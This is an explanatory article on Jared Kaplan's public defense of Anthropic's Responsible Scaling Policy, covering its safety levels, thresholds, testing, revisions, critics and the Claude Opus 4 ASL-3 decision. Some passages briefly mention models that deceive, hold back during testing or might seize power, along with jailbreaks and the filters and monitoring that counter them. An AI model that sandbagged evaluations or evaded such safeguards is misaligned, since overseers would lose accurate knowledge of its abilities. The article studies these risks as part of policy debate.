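# Jared Kaplan's public defense of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

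## Kaplan's role and how the policy worked

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks from its own AI models, which are called Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other company had a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Until February 2026, the core of the policy was a promise not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, has publicly defended this approach since 2023, including as a prototype for regulation.

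Kaplan is a theoretical physicist and Anthropic's chief science officer. Before co-founding the company, he was a research consultant at OpenAI, according to Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks*. He was first author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which showed that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers add computing power, data and parameters. A tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by roughly a tenth. In October 2024, Anthropic named Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes sure the policy is carried out, in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and a co-author of the scaling paper.

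People who trust the scaling curve can predict from the size of the computers on order that much more capable models are coming, but not when a particular dangerous skill will appear. They have reason to decide on safeguards early, since misuse filters and security systems take months to build, and to keep testing for the skill along the way.

### Safety levels and thresholds

The policy covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic handled misinformation, fraud and hateful content under a separate Usage Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) used "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

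Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, was the last version to follow the original design. It was organized around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of security and deployment safeguards. Anthropic modeled them loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. In the 2023 version, the term referred to both models and safeguards. From version 2.0 on, it referred only to safeguards, so a model could need ASL-3 security without needing ASL-3 protections against misuse.

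ASL-2, the baseline, included training models to refuse harmful requests, publishing a description of each significant new model, and keeping security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers.

ASL-3 sets standards for deployment and security. The deployment standard required Anthropic to show that its defenses would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) lists the four layers it planned in October 2024: access controls fitted to the type of user, real-time classifiers that scan prompts and answers, slower monitoring that examines conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals). The security standard protects the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It covered attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies, among others,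 but not by state programs that single out Anthropic or by the most sophisticated insiders. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

Version 2.2 left ASL-4 mostly blank, apart from a remark that its security half would protect against theft by states.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Thresholds and safeguards together form an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. Version 2.2 had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D).

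| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 deployment and security safeguards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state program | ASL-4 deployment and security safeguards (expected) |
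| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case as well |

Only the last of these came with an explicit calculation. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. It estimated that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year, and improvements made after the main training run a further factor of 3, though this last figure was an informal guess. Together these multiply to about 35-fold annual growth in "effective compute", which expresses all kinds of progress as an equivalent increase in hardware. A model would cross the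 AI R&D-5 threshold if it compressed two years of this growth into one, which means growth of 35 × 35, or somewhat over a thousandfold.

CBRN-3 was much harder to define. The test compared what an attacker with funding, up to a year and no initial specialist knowledge could achieve with full access to the model against what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic conceded in its footnotes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure exactly where to set the threshold. It kept a more specific list of worrying capabilities, which it treated as sensitive and planned to share only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks, but committed to keep assessing them and decide later.

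### Testing

Anthropic used a preliminary check to decide whether a model needed the full set of tests. The check assessed whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them, meaning that its effective compute had grown at least fourfold or that six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at his discretion.

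Staff began the full assessment by mapping the ways someone could use the model to do catastrophic harm. They then ran capability evaluations, which test whether a model has reached, or may have reached, a threshold. They had to test versions without safety training, since an attacker might steal the weights or find a jailbreak. They also had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, using tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Finally, they made an informal forecast of how much further the model might improve before the next round. The full assessment was supposed to take about a month.

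To stay at ASL-2 under this procedure, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", even if no test had found the dangerous capability. Version 1.0 of the policy had relied on tests specified beforehand. Anthropic dropped this requirement in 2024 because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and because fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger too early. The change made the assessment more adaptable but left more to the judgment of the people who read the results.

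### Who decided

Those people were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They received a Capability Report on the tests and, where ASL-3 applied, a Safeguards Report on the defenses, and they made the final decision on both. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the reports with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

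The trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It can elect and remove a majority of the company's board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock market listing. Version 2.2 of the policy gave neither the trust nor the board a vote on whether a given model met the standard, but the board did have to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust.

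Most of the other checks could expose a decision but not stop it. Staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports, notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2, and seek the views of outside experts. About once a year it would also commission an outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that Anthropic had skipped a step, but was not asked to assess whether it had judged a model correctly. If the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the interpretation of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer prevailed until the next update. As Responsible Scaling Officer from October 2024, Kaplan was both a public advocate of the policy and one of the two people who applied it.

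### An invented example

Suppose that in the summer of 2025 Anthropic trains a model, M, with five times the effective compute of the last model it tested in full. This exceeds the fourfold threshold, so M needs the full assessment. For the biological part, testers give a version of M without refusal training to twenty science graduates who have never worked in a laboratory. Twenty others get only the online resources of 2023. Both groups write plans for producing a dangerous pathogen, and specialists mark the plans out of 100. The group with M averages 45 and the other group 30. Every plan still contains a mistake that would make it fail, but the specialists disagree about whether a patient person with money and a year to spend could get M to find the mistakes.

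With this result, Anthropic can't make the case that M is safely below CBRN-3. Version 2.2 therefore requires ASL-3 deployment and security safeguards, even without proof that M has crossed CBRN-3. Anthropic notifies the US government, and the testers begin a follow-up assessment to confirm that M is well short of CBRN-4.

If the safeguards are ready, staff write a Safeguards Report with evidence that hired attackers could not consistently get help with weapons past the filters and that the weights are well protected. The two executives accept the report and send the documents to the board and the trust. M goes on sale after a clean follow-up assessment, and work on its successor continues. The executives must approve the safeguards again at least once a year.

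Suppose the security half is finished but the filters still let too many jailbreaks through. Anthropic can release M without waiting for better filters, because the policy allowed the two executives to approve interim measures. These were quicker or simpler substitutes that had to give "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic might block M from answering any question about virology, or pass such questions to an older and weaker model. The executives share this plan with the board and the trust, and M goes on sale without answering virology questions itself. Anthropic must hold M back only if no substitute works. If customers already have M by then, Anthropic must replace it with a weaker model. Training can continue even then, because the policy made further training depend only on the security half.

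The policy required a pause in training when the security half was missing. Anthropic could store M's weights on an isolated network that met the standard on its own, but if it could not do that, it would have to delete them. Meanwhile, it could not train any other model as capable as M. Staff would measure new models' capabilities during training, and if one became as capable as M, they would stop the run until ASL-3 security was in place and they had established that it was sufficient.

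The policy included a duty to pause, but several less drastic steps came first, and Anthropic itself wrote that the stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". Much depended on whether a stopgap gave the same assurance as the full standard, which the two executives also had to judge. Anthropic faced the first half of this example with a real model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

A footnote to version 2.2's rule on policy changes also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

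### Versions of the policy

Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The dates are those in the changelog that Anthropic appends to the policy.

- 1.0 (September 19, 2023): Anthropic introduced the safety levels and the promise to pause.
- 2.0 (October 15, 2024): it separated capability thresholds from safeguards and replaced fixed tests with the duty to make a positive case.
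- 2.1 (March 31, 2025): it added CBRN-4 and split the AI R&D threshold in two.
- 2.2 (May 14, 2025): it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, where it had previously excluded only those working for a state.
- 3.0 (February 24, 2026): it rewrote the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause alone.
- 3.1 (April 2, 2026): it clarified the AI R&D threshold and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.
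- 3.2 (April 29, 2026): it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk assessments and to approve the reviewers.
- 3.3 (May 26, 2026): it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- 3.4 (July 8, 2026): it revised the AI R&D threshold again and narrowed the group of employees who must receive its risk assessments entirely unredacted, to a minimum of 200.

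## Kaplan's argument for conditional pauses, and the case for pausing at once

In December 2023, three months after Anthropic published the policy, Kaplan defended it in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), which he submitted to a session on risk and "doomsday scenarios". The forum was a series of meetings between US senators and outside experts. He had made some of the same points at the Bloomberg Technology Summit on October 24, according to City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*. In the statement he mostly wrote as "we" and took some sentences almost unchanged from Anthropic's announcement of the policy (2023), so his own reasoning is hard to separate from the company's.

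### The argument in six premises

1. Safety research needs the most capable models. Kaplan expected that many of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that researchers would need large models to show whether large models are dangerous. This is an empirical claim. It would be false if researchers could find the same problems, and test the remedies, on small models.
2. Safety requirements should grow with the danger. This is mainly a value judgment, but it assumes that developers can tell how dangerous a model is before it does harm. A catastrophe involving a model that had passed its tests would refute that assumption.
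3. A pause that ends when the safeguards are ready rewards a company for building them. Kaplan wrote that the policy "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", because solving them allows the company to go on scaling. This is a prediction about how companies behave. It fails if a company at the limit has a cheaper way out.
4. Models from one safety level help to build the safeguards for the next. This is also empirical. It would be little comfort if the same models sped up work on capabilities more than work on safety.
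5. Rivals may adopt similar policies. Kaplan hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems. The hope fails if rivals decline, or if they publish policies that demand much less.
6. Regulators can learn from the trial. Kaplan called such policies a "valuable prototype and test case" for regulation. The claim would be wrong if lawmakers ignored the trial, or copied the paperwork and left out the safeguards.

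Kaplan offered the fifth premise as a hope, to the Senate and at the summit. He stated the first with more confidence, but another part of his statement weakens it. He described experiments in which Anthropic trains traits such as deception into models too small to be dangerous, in order to predict when those traits will emerge at larger scale. If that works, researchers need large models mainly to check the predictions. Kaplan also acknowledged that safety research on frontier models could speed up the release of dangerous technology. He weighed this against the risk that cautious researchers would fall far behind the frontier and learn too little, and called the choice a balancing act.

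None of the six premises is a reason not to pause immediately, so Kaplan also needed to assume that current models, and the next ones up to the threshold, were safe enough to build. He told the senators twice that existing systems posed no imminent concern. At the summit he said that people could get around the guardrails of "basically every AI model out there", and wondered whether much more powerful systems would be controllable. People who wanted an immediate pause doubted that anyone would notice in time when the danger became real.

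### The case for pausing at once

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kaplan's session of the Senate forum also included Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Neither Kaplan's statement nor City AM's report contains a direct exchange with Bourgon or any advocate of a pause.

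Two other people did answer the pause advocates in October 2023, and both had ties to Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who wrote *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *We're not ready* (2023), worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and was married to the company's president. He had also helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies.

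Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) raised a political objection in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, published on the day of the Bloomberg summit. They accused people in AI safety of endorsing responsible scaling in public while privately believing that all progress toward human-level AI should stop. As a result, they wrote, people they lobbied kept telling them that they were a minority. They also complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was using the policy to make a moratorium look extreme. According to a transcript in the comments on Hubinger's post, Amodei had said on a podcast on October 6 that pausing was an "extreme position" that made little sense to him, though he had some sympathy with it. A reader replied to Leahy and Alfour that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest. For example, the reader argued, someone can want a minimum wage of $20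 and ask for $15.

Karnofsky publicly held the view that Leahy and Alfour described. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if companies built advanced AI soon and on the current path. If it were up to him, the world would immediately pause work on larger models, better algorithms and the production of advanced chips, with regulation to enforce the pause. But he feared that a campaign for this would produce only a partial pause. Researchers might move to countries without a ban, or a ban on large training runs might leave chips and algorithms improving, so that progress would jump when the ban ended. He still thought a US law against training runs above the current size would probably be good. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and there was a good chance that the next president would cancel it. He preferred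 conditional pauses because people who thought the danger was distant or manageable could also agree to them.

Hubinger welcomed the pressure from pause campaigners but argued that they had no definite proposal. Anyone who wants a pause, he wrote, must have some condition in mind for ending it, and can ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. Someone with no such condition wants a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic for the time being. He also expected companies to give up future profits more readily than present ones. In his plan, companies would first make commitments, which governments would then turn into law.

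A commenter defended the six-month pause and proposed extending it until countries had agreed on acceptable scaling policies. The commenter did not expect the next generation of models to be catastrophic, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Hubinger's point about end conditions does not answer this objection, because people who agree on when a pause should end can still disagree about whether it should start today.

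In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos (2023), founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, objected that these policies permit scaling by default. He compared them with practice in other dangerous industries, where a company first states how much risk is acceptable and then shows that its own risk is below that level. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs with no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 years. Anthropic named worrying capabilities but gave no such figure. Campos informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew on the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction, and their answers were above 1 percent, some as high as 5 percent. The poll is weak evidence of the true risk, but it shows that Anthropic could follow its policy fully while running a risk that some informed people thought intolerable.

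Hubinger replied under Campos's post that he also thought the existing policies were insufficient. He wrote that they disagreed about whether weak rules make stronger ones easier to pass later. He expected AI's growing economic importance to give lawmakers many chances to improve a first law. Campos thought there was too little time for that, and that companies would persuade governments to adopt the weak version.

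Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, doubted that version 1.0 of the policy could cause a pause at all. He argued that it made further training depend on security measures Anthropic already knew how to carry out, and that no discovery about a model's behavior would stop the company for good. Hubinger answered that the measures had to be in place before Anthropic had an ASL-3 model, so a delay in the security work could still force a pause. He conceded that this was a fairly weak commitment and that much depended on how Anthropic would define ASL-4. Habryka was right about version 1.0. It could cause a delay, but it did not yet describe any danger that Anthropic could not resolve by finishing a list of tasks.

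The last objection was that the tests might miss the danger. Hubinger distinguished tests of what a model could do if it tried from tests of what it would try to do. He thought researchers could do the first kind reliably, by fine-tuning the model to perform the task. Nobody yet knew how to do the second kind, so he wanted policies to leave an explicit gap for it. Companies whose models might be able to seize power would then have to stop until they understood the models well enough to do the second kind of test.

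One critic in the comments doubted even the first kind of test, because outsiders may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities than the testers had, and a capable model may hold back during testing. Tests also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Hubinger accepted the last point and said it was why he put his hopes in understanding how models work. His plan and Kaplan's second premise therefore depended on research that had not yet succeeded.

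### Whether the incentive survives if the company can rewrite the rule

Kaplan's argument depends mostly on his third premise, which assumes that a company that reaches a threshold must either stop or finish the safeguards. But a company that writes its own rule can also change the rule or judge that the model has not reached the threshold.

If the company considers only the burden on itself, it will build the safeguards only if that is less burdensome than pausing, rewriting the rule or making a convenient judgment. The threat of a longer pause makes pausing more burdensome, but once pausing is more burdensome than at least one of the other two alternatives, lengthening it further adds no incentive to build the safeguards.

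Suppose a pause would cost $3 billion, and rewriting the rule or making a convenient judgment would each cost $500 million in lost trust. If safeguards cost $200 million, the company builds them. At the next level, safeguards cost $2 billion. A company that could not escape its rule would still build them, because a pause costs more, but a company that can rewrite the rule saves $1.5 billion by rewriting it. The incentive therefore fails once safeguards cost more than evading the rule, which is likely to happen with the most dangerous models.

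Karnofsky later described a similar pattern inside Anthropic. He joined the company in January 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy, which he explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He believed the old policy had pushed staff to make the models much harder to jailbreak than they otherwise would have, since the goal was ambitious but achievable. The next level seemed to require protection against state hackers, which he thought might mean pausing for years. He then felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. Karnofsky was arguing for the rewrite, so he had reason to stress the old policy's faults, but admitting to this pressure did not make his employer look good.

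Anthropic described the first version of the policy as a framework that "will evolve over time", although its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Under version 1.0, danger from other companies' models did not excuse Anthropic from pausing, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. By version 2.0, Anthropic had replaced this exception with the broader one for competitors.

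METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had suggested a similar exception from the start. A company could continue if others' scaling was too dangerous and it had tried everything else, but it had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Having to disclose this would have discouraged companies from using the exception. Campos called the exception a "white knight clause" and objected that every AI company thinks of itself as the good one.

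According to Karnofsky, the original idea never depended on an unbreakable promise, and he had not counted a voluntary pause among the main goals. He argued that a company that publishes a standard will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. That incentive can survive even if the company can rewrite the standard, as long as rewriting it is embarrassing too. Kaplan described a different mechanism to the Senate, in which the company must stop until the safeguards are ready. This mechanism requires something to keep the company from changing the rule.

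Competition makes this harder, because a company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals. If they all adopted the same rule, as Kaplan hoped, each would lose fewer customers by pausing, but each could still rewrite its own policy. When Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026, Kaplan gave competition as a reason, as quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Companies could not rewrite a law themselves, so his third premise depends heavily on his sixth. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that they could not replace regulation. In his statement to the senators, Kaplan presented regulation as something that might follow and did not warn them that the voluntary policy would be insufficient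 on its own.

Without a law, the consequences of rewriting a policy depend on how people react. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, Habryka thought in 2026 that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still answer for breaking its promises. Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, with no presumption against change. His approach makes it easier to repair bad rules, but also to drop good ones. Habryka's approach discourages companies from breaking promises, but may lead them to promise less. Karnofsky wrote that if he had foreseen how strongly people would resist revisions, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy.

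## The charges of vagueness and self-policing, tested against Anthropic's record

Anthropic made its first large revision of the policy in October 2024, the month Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer. SaferAI, the nonprofit that Campos founded, soon objected to the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), or version 2.0. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, and was in effect asking the public to "trust us to handle it appropriately". He had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology advanced.

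### What version 2.0 changed

SaferAI's example was the threshold for dangerous autonomy. Under version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it succeeded at 50 percent of a list of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. SaferAI compared this with a threshold in version 2.0, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anyone with the model and the task list can calculate a success rate, but deciding whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job takes much more judgment.

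| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 50 percent success on listed tasks triggers ASL-3 | Success on a wide range of software tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours triggers more testing |
| AI research | No separate threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher, or roughly a thousandfold growth in effective compute in a year |
| Weapons | "Substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training |
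| Longest gap between full tests | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months | Fourfold growth, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold | No fixed size |

SaferAI's comparison was slightly misleading, because the two thresholds measure different abilities. The real successor to the 50 percent test was a "checkpoint" for software engineering. Anthropic would run further tests on a model that reached it, and aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then. The new requirement was vaguer, and it was also weaker, because reaching the checkpoint no longer triggered the safeguards automatically. Anthropic explained that it no longer believed ASL-3 was necessary for the level of autonomy it had first considered.

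The charge fits the weapons threshold less well, since version 1.0 had no number for it either. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that tests for such risks were "fundamentally difficult" and that experts disagreed about how an attack would unfold. Even the 50 percent figure was not fixed. If a model passed the test and Anthropic then judged the test too cautious, it could write a new one, but it had to amend the published policy, with the board's approval, before it continued training. From version 2.0 on, staff could change a test without amending the policy, which made changes harder for outsiders to notice.

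The safeguards changed in the same way. Version 1.0 required that world-class experts spend at least many dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from an ASL-3 model, and fail. In version 2.0, attackers with realistic resources had to be "highly unlikely" to get such help consistently, and Anthropic said in a footnote that it had not specified the hours or a passing score. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that almost nothing was fixed in advance any more, and that employees would design the tests as they went and send the results to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model.

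Kaplan does not appear to have answered SaferAI by name. Anthropic explained in the changelog that specific methods went out of date as research advanced, and that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict how large a safety buffer should be. These are good reasons not to fix every test for years, but weaker reasons not to publish the tests and passing scores for each new model before running the tests. Publishing them would have kept the flexibility and let outsiders see whether the company changed them after it saw the results.

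Anthropic came first in SaferAI's 2025 ratings of AI companies with 35 percent, but its score was lower than in October 2024. SaferAI was also the critic, so the lower score does not independently support the criticism.

### The 2024 compliance review

Along with version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. The company reported four cases in which it had not met the full letter of the requirements, and judged that all four posed minimal risk.

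- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic wrote that the extra time had improved them.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks listed in the policy, which it called placeholders, without amending the policy. It considered the text ambiguous on whether it had to.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step, or taking the best of several answers.
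- In one subject, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

The three-day delay matters least. Without the missing techniques, the tests could have failed to detect a dangerous ability. For example, if a model gives a working answer once in ten tries, a test with one try per question will show a 10 percent success rate, but an attacker who collects ten answers and can recognize a good one will succeed about 65 percent of the time. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

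The buffer was part of the design for keeping a model from becoming dangerous between two tests. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, a test with a sixfold buffer gives a warning at 100. A model at 99 units passes, and after fourfold growth Anthropic tests its successor at 396, still below 600. But if the buffer is actually threefold, the danger begins at 300, and the successor can pass that point before anyone tests it. Anthropic had relied on rough predictions instead of a measured buffer in that subject. It argued that this was safe enough while abilities were growing smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

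In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the rule. It extended the three-month interval to six months, clarified the text on replacing tasks, and dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test more often but less well. That may be true, and some rules do prove bad in practice. But a company that rewrites the rules it fails to meet can also report better compliance the next year without changing its conduct.

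The review is fairly good evidence that Anthropic looked for breaches and was willing to publish small ones, since it had little to gain by inventing them. It is much weaker evidence that there were no larger ones, because Anthropic chose what to examine, judged how serious each failure was, and wrote the public account.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Kaplan explained the decision in a TIME interview reported in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

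The company had run "uplift" trials, which measure how much a model without safeguards helps a novice with the work of making a biological weapon. Biosecurity experts graded the results. Kaplan told Perrigo that participants did significantly better with Claude Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), its technical report on the model, also covers experts' attempts to get dangerous help, questions about virology, and a test of whether the model could help someone get past DNA order screening. From all these tests, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the level of help that called for ASL-3.

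Kaplan said Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". A trial can show that a model is more helpful than a search engine without showing that the extra help would be enough to produce a weapon. He said the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it was unsure whether a model could help a novice terrorist, and gave Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, as an example. If further tests showed that the model did not need ASL-3, Anthropic could return it to ASL-2.

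Kaplan was applying a rule from version 2.0 that required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic had anticipated in a footnote that there might be a substantial period when it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk.

This counts against SaferAI's view of version 2.0. Papadatos had warned that a qualitative threshold would let the company shift the standard in its own favor, but here the vagueness favored caution. If the threshold had been a fixed score and the model had fallen just below it, Anthropic could have released the model under ASL-2, however worried the experts were.

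#### The safeguards and their limits

The safeguards Perrigo described included improved classifiers, which could now detect the long series of specific questions that someone building a biological weapon might ask. Anthropic also monitored use and removed people who kept trying to jailbreak the model. It offered rewards for "universal" jailbreaks, which disable all of a model's safeguards at once. One researcher had received $25,000 for finding one, and Anthropic had fixed the flaw. The company had also strengthened its computer security to make theft harder.

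Kaplan did not want to claim that the system was "perfect in any way", only that Anthropic had made it very difficult to jailbreak. He also said the company was not trying to block every misuse. Some biological weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic, but Anthropic was aiming its filters narrowly at the worst cases, partly to keep the model useful to legitimate customers. He acknowledged that the company still considered itself vulnerable to state-backed hackers.

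A narrow filter gives users less to complain about, but it has to work almost every time on the cases it covers. Kaplan said that most terrorist attacks might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. If a single successful attacker can do that much harm, one person's discovery of a universal jailbreak is worrying, even though Anthropic fixed it. However, that person found the flaw through the reward program before any known attacker did, which was the program's purpose.

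Kaplan said earlier that May that Anthropic didn't want to affect customers and was trying to be "proactively prepared". This fits the incentive he had described to the Senate. He also hoped Anthropic could influence the rest of the industry by showing that it could restrain itself without losing money.

However, the case tested the easier part of his argument. Anthropic had the safeguards ready and could sell the model the day it announced it. The decision shows that the company would accept extra work and some inconvenience to customers on uncertain evidence, but not whether it would have kept its promise if the filters had needed another year and the delay had meant losing sales to OpenAI and Google.

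### Two changes to the rules before the release

#### Insiders and the security standard

On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of the policy, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its policy page. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, even those who did not work for a foreign government. Anthropic defined these insiders as people who have access to the systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access.

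The word "sophisticated" therefore referred to a person's access rather than skill. The ASL-3 standard had previously required protection against, for example, an engineer who worked on those systems every day and decided to steal the weights out of anger or for money. The new wording covered only employees who had no such access and could not request it. Anthropic promised to keep improving its protections as it prepared for higher levels, but it could now declare that it met ASL-3 without guarding against such an engineer.

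Anthropic justified the change by pointing to the kind of danger CBRN-3 describes, in which many people have access to an unguarded model. On this view, one thief with a copy matters less than a flaw that exposes the model to everyone. That is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer. But a thief could also post them online, which would give many people access to an unguarded model.

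The timing made the change look worse than its content alone would. Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it first had to certify compliance. While preparing the security report, it may have discovered that the old wording required more than the danger justified, or that it could not meet the old requirement in time. Outsiders could not tell from the published text which explanation applied, and the two have very different implications for Kaplan's claim that the policy pushes the company to build safeguards.

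#### Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4 in time

The other dispute was about a promise Anthropic made in version 1.0 of the policy, in 2023. It committed to define ASL-4 capabilities, and tests that would give warning of them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. This answered an obvious objection to the design, that the higher levels had been left blank, because Anthropic would always have to define each level before it reached the one below.

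In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in Obsolete at the time of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused the company of retreating from its commitments. Anthropic had dropped the promise less than two months earlier, in version 2.1. It explained in the changelog that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so having to define a whole level in advance would add "unnecessary complexity". Instead, it committed to reconsider the full list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

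The word "quietly" is only partly fair, since Anthropic recorded the change and gave a reason. In the same update, it added CBRN-4, which it defined as enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to come close to a world-class state weapons program. According to Claude Opus 4's system card, Anthropic had experts test the model for ASL-4 dangers in biology before releasing it.

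Anthropic had therefore done much of what it promised by the time it released the model, although version 1.0 of the policy had set the deadline before training. It had described the next danger in biology and had a way to test for it. It had not described ASL-4 safeguards in any detail, but the 2023 promise concerned capabilities and tests. The larger loss was that Anthropic would no longer have to define the next level before training a model that needed the current one, which Lovely was right to see as a retreat.

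### Ratings by outsiders

Both changes were legitimate under the policy's own procedure, which required the board's approval. Perrigo noted that Anthropic judged its own compliance and faced no penalty for a breach except damage to its reputation, but he also wrote that it had kept to the policy so far.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent. The median was 18 percent, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The study comes from SaferAI, and Campos and Papadatos both worked on it, so it is a more detailed version of the same organization's criticism.

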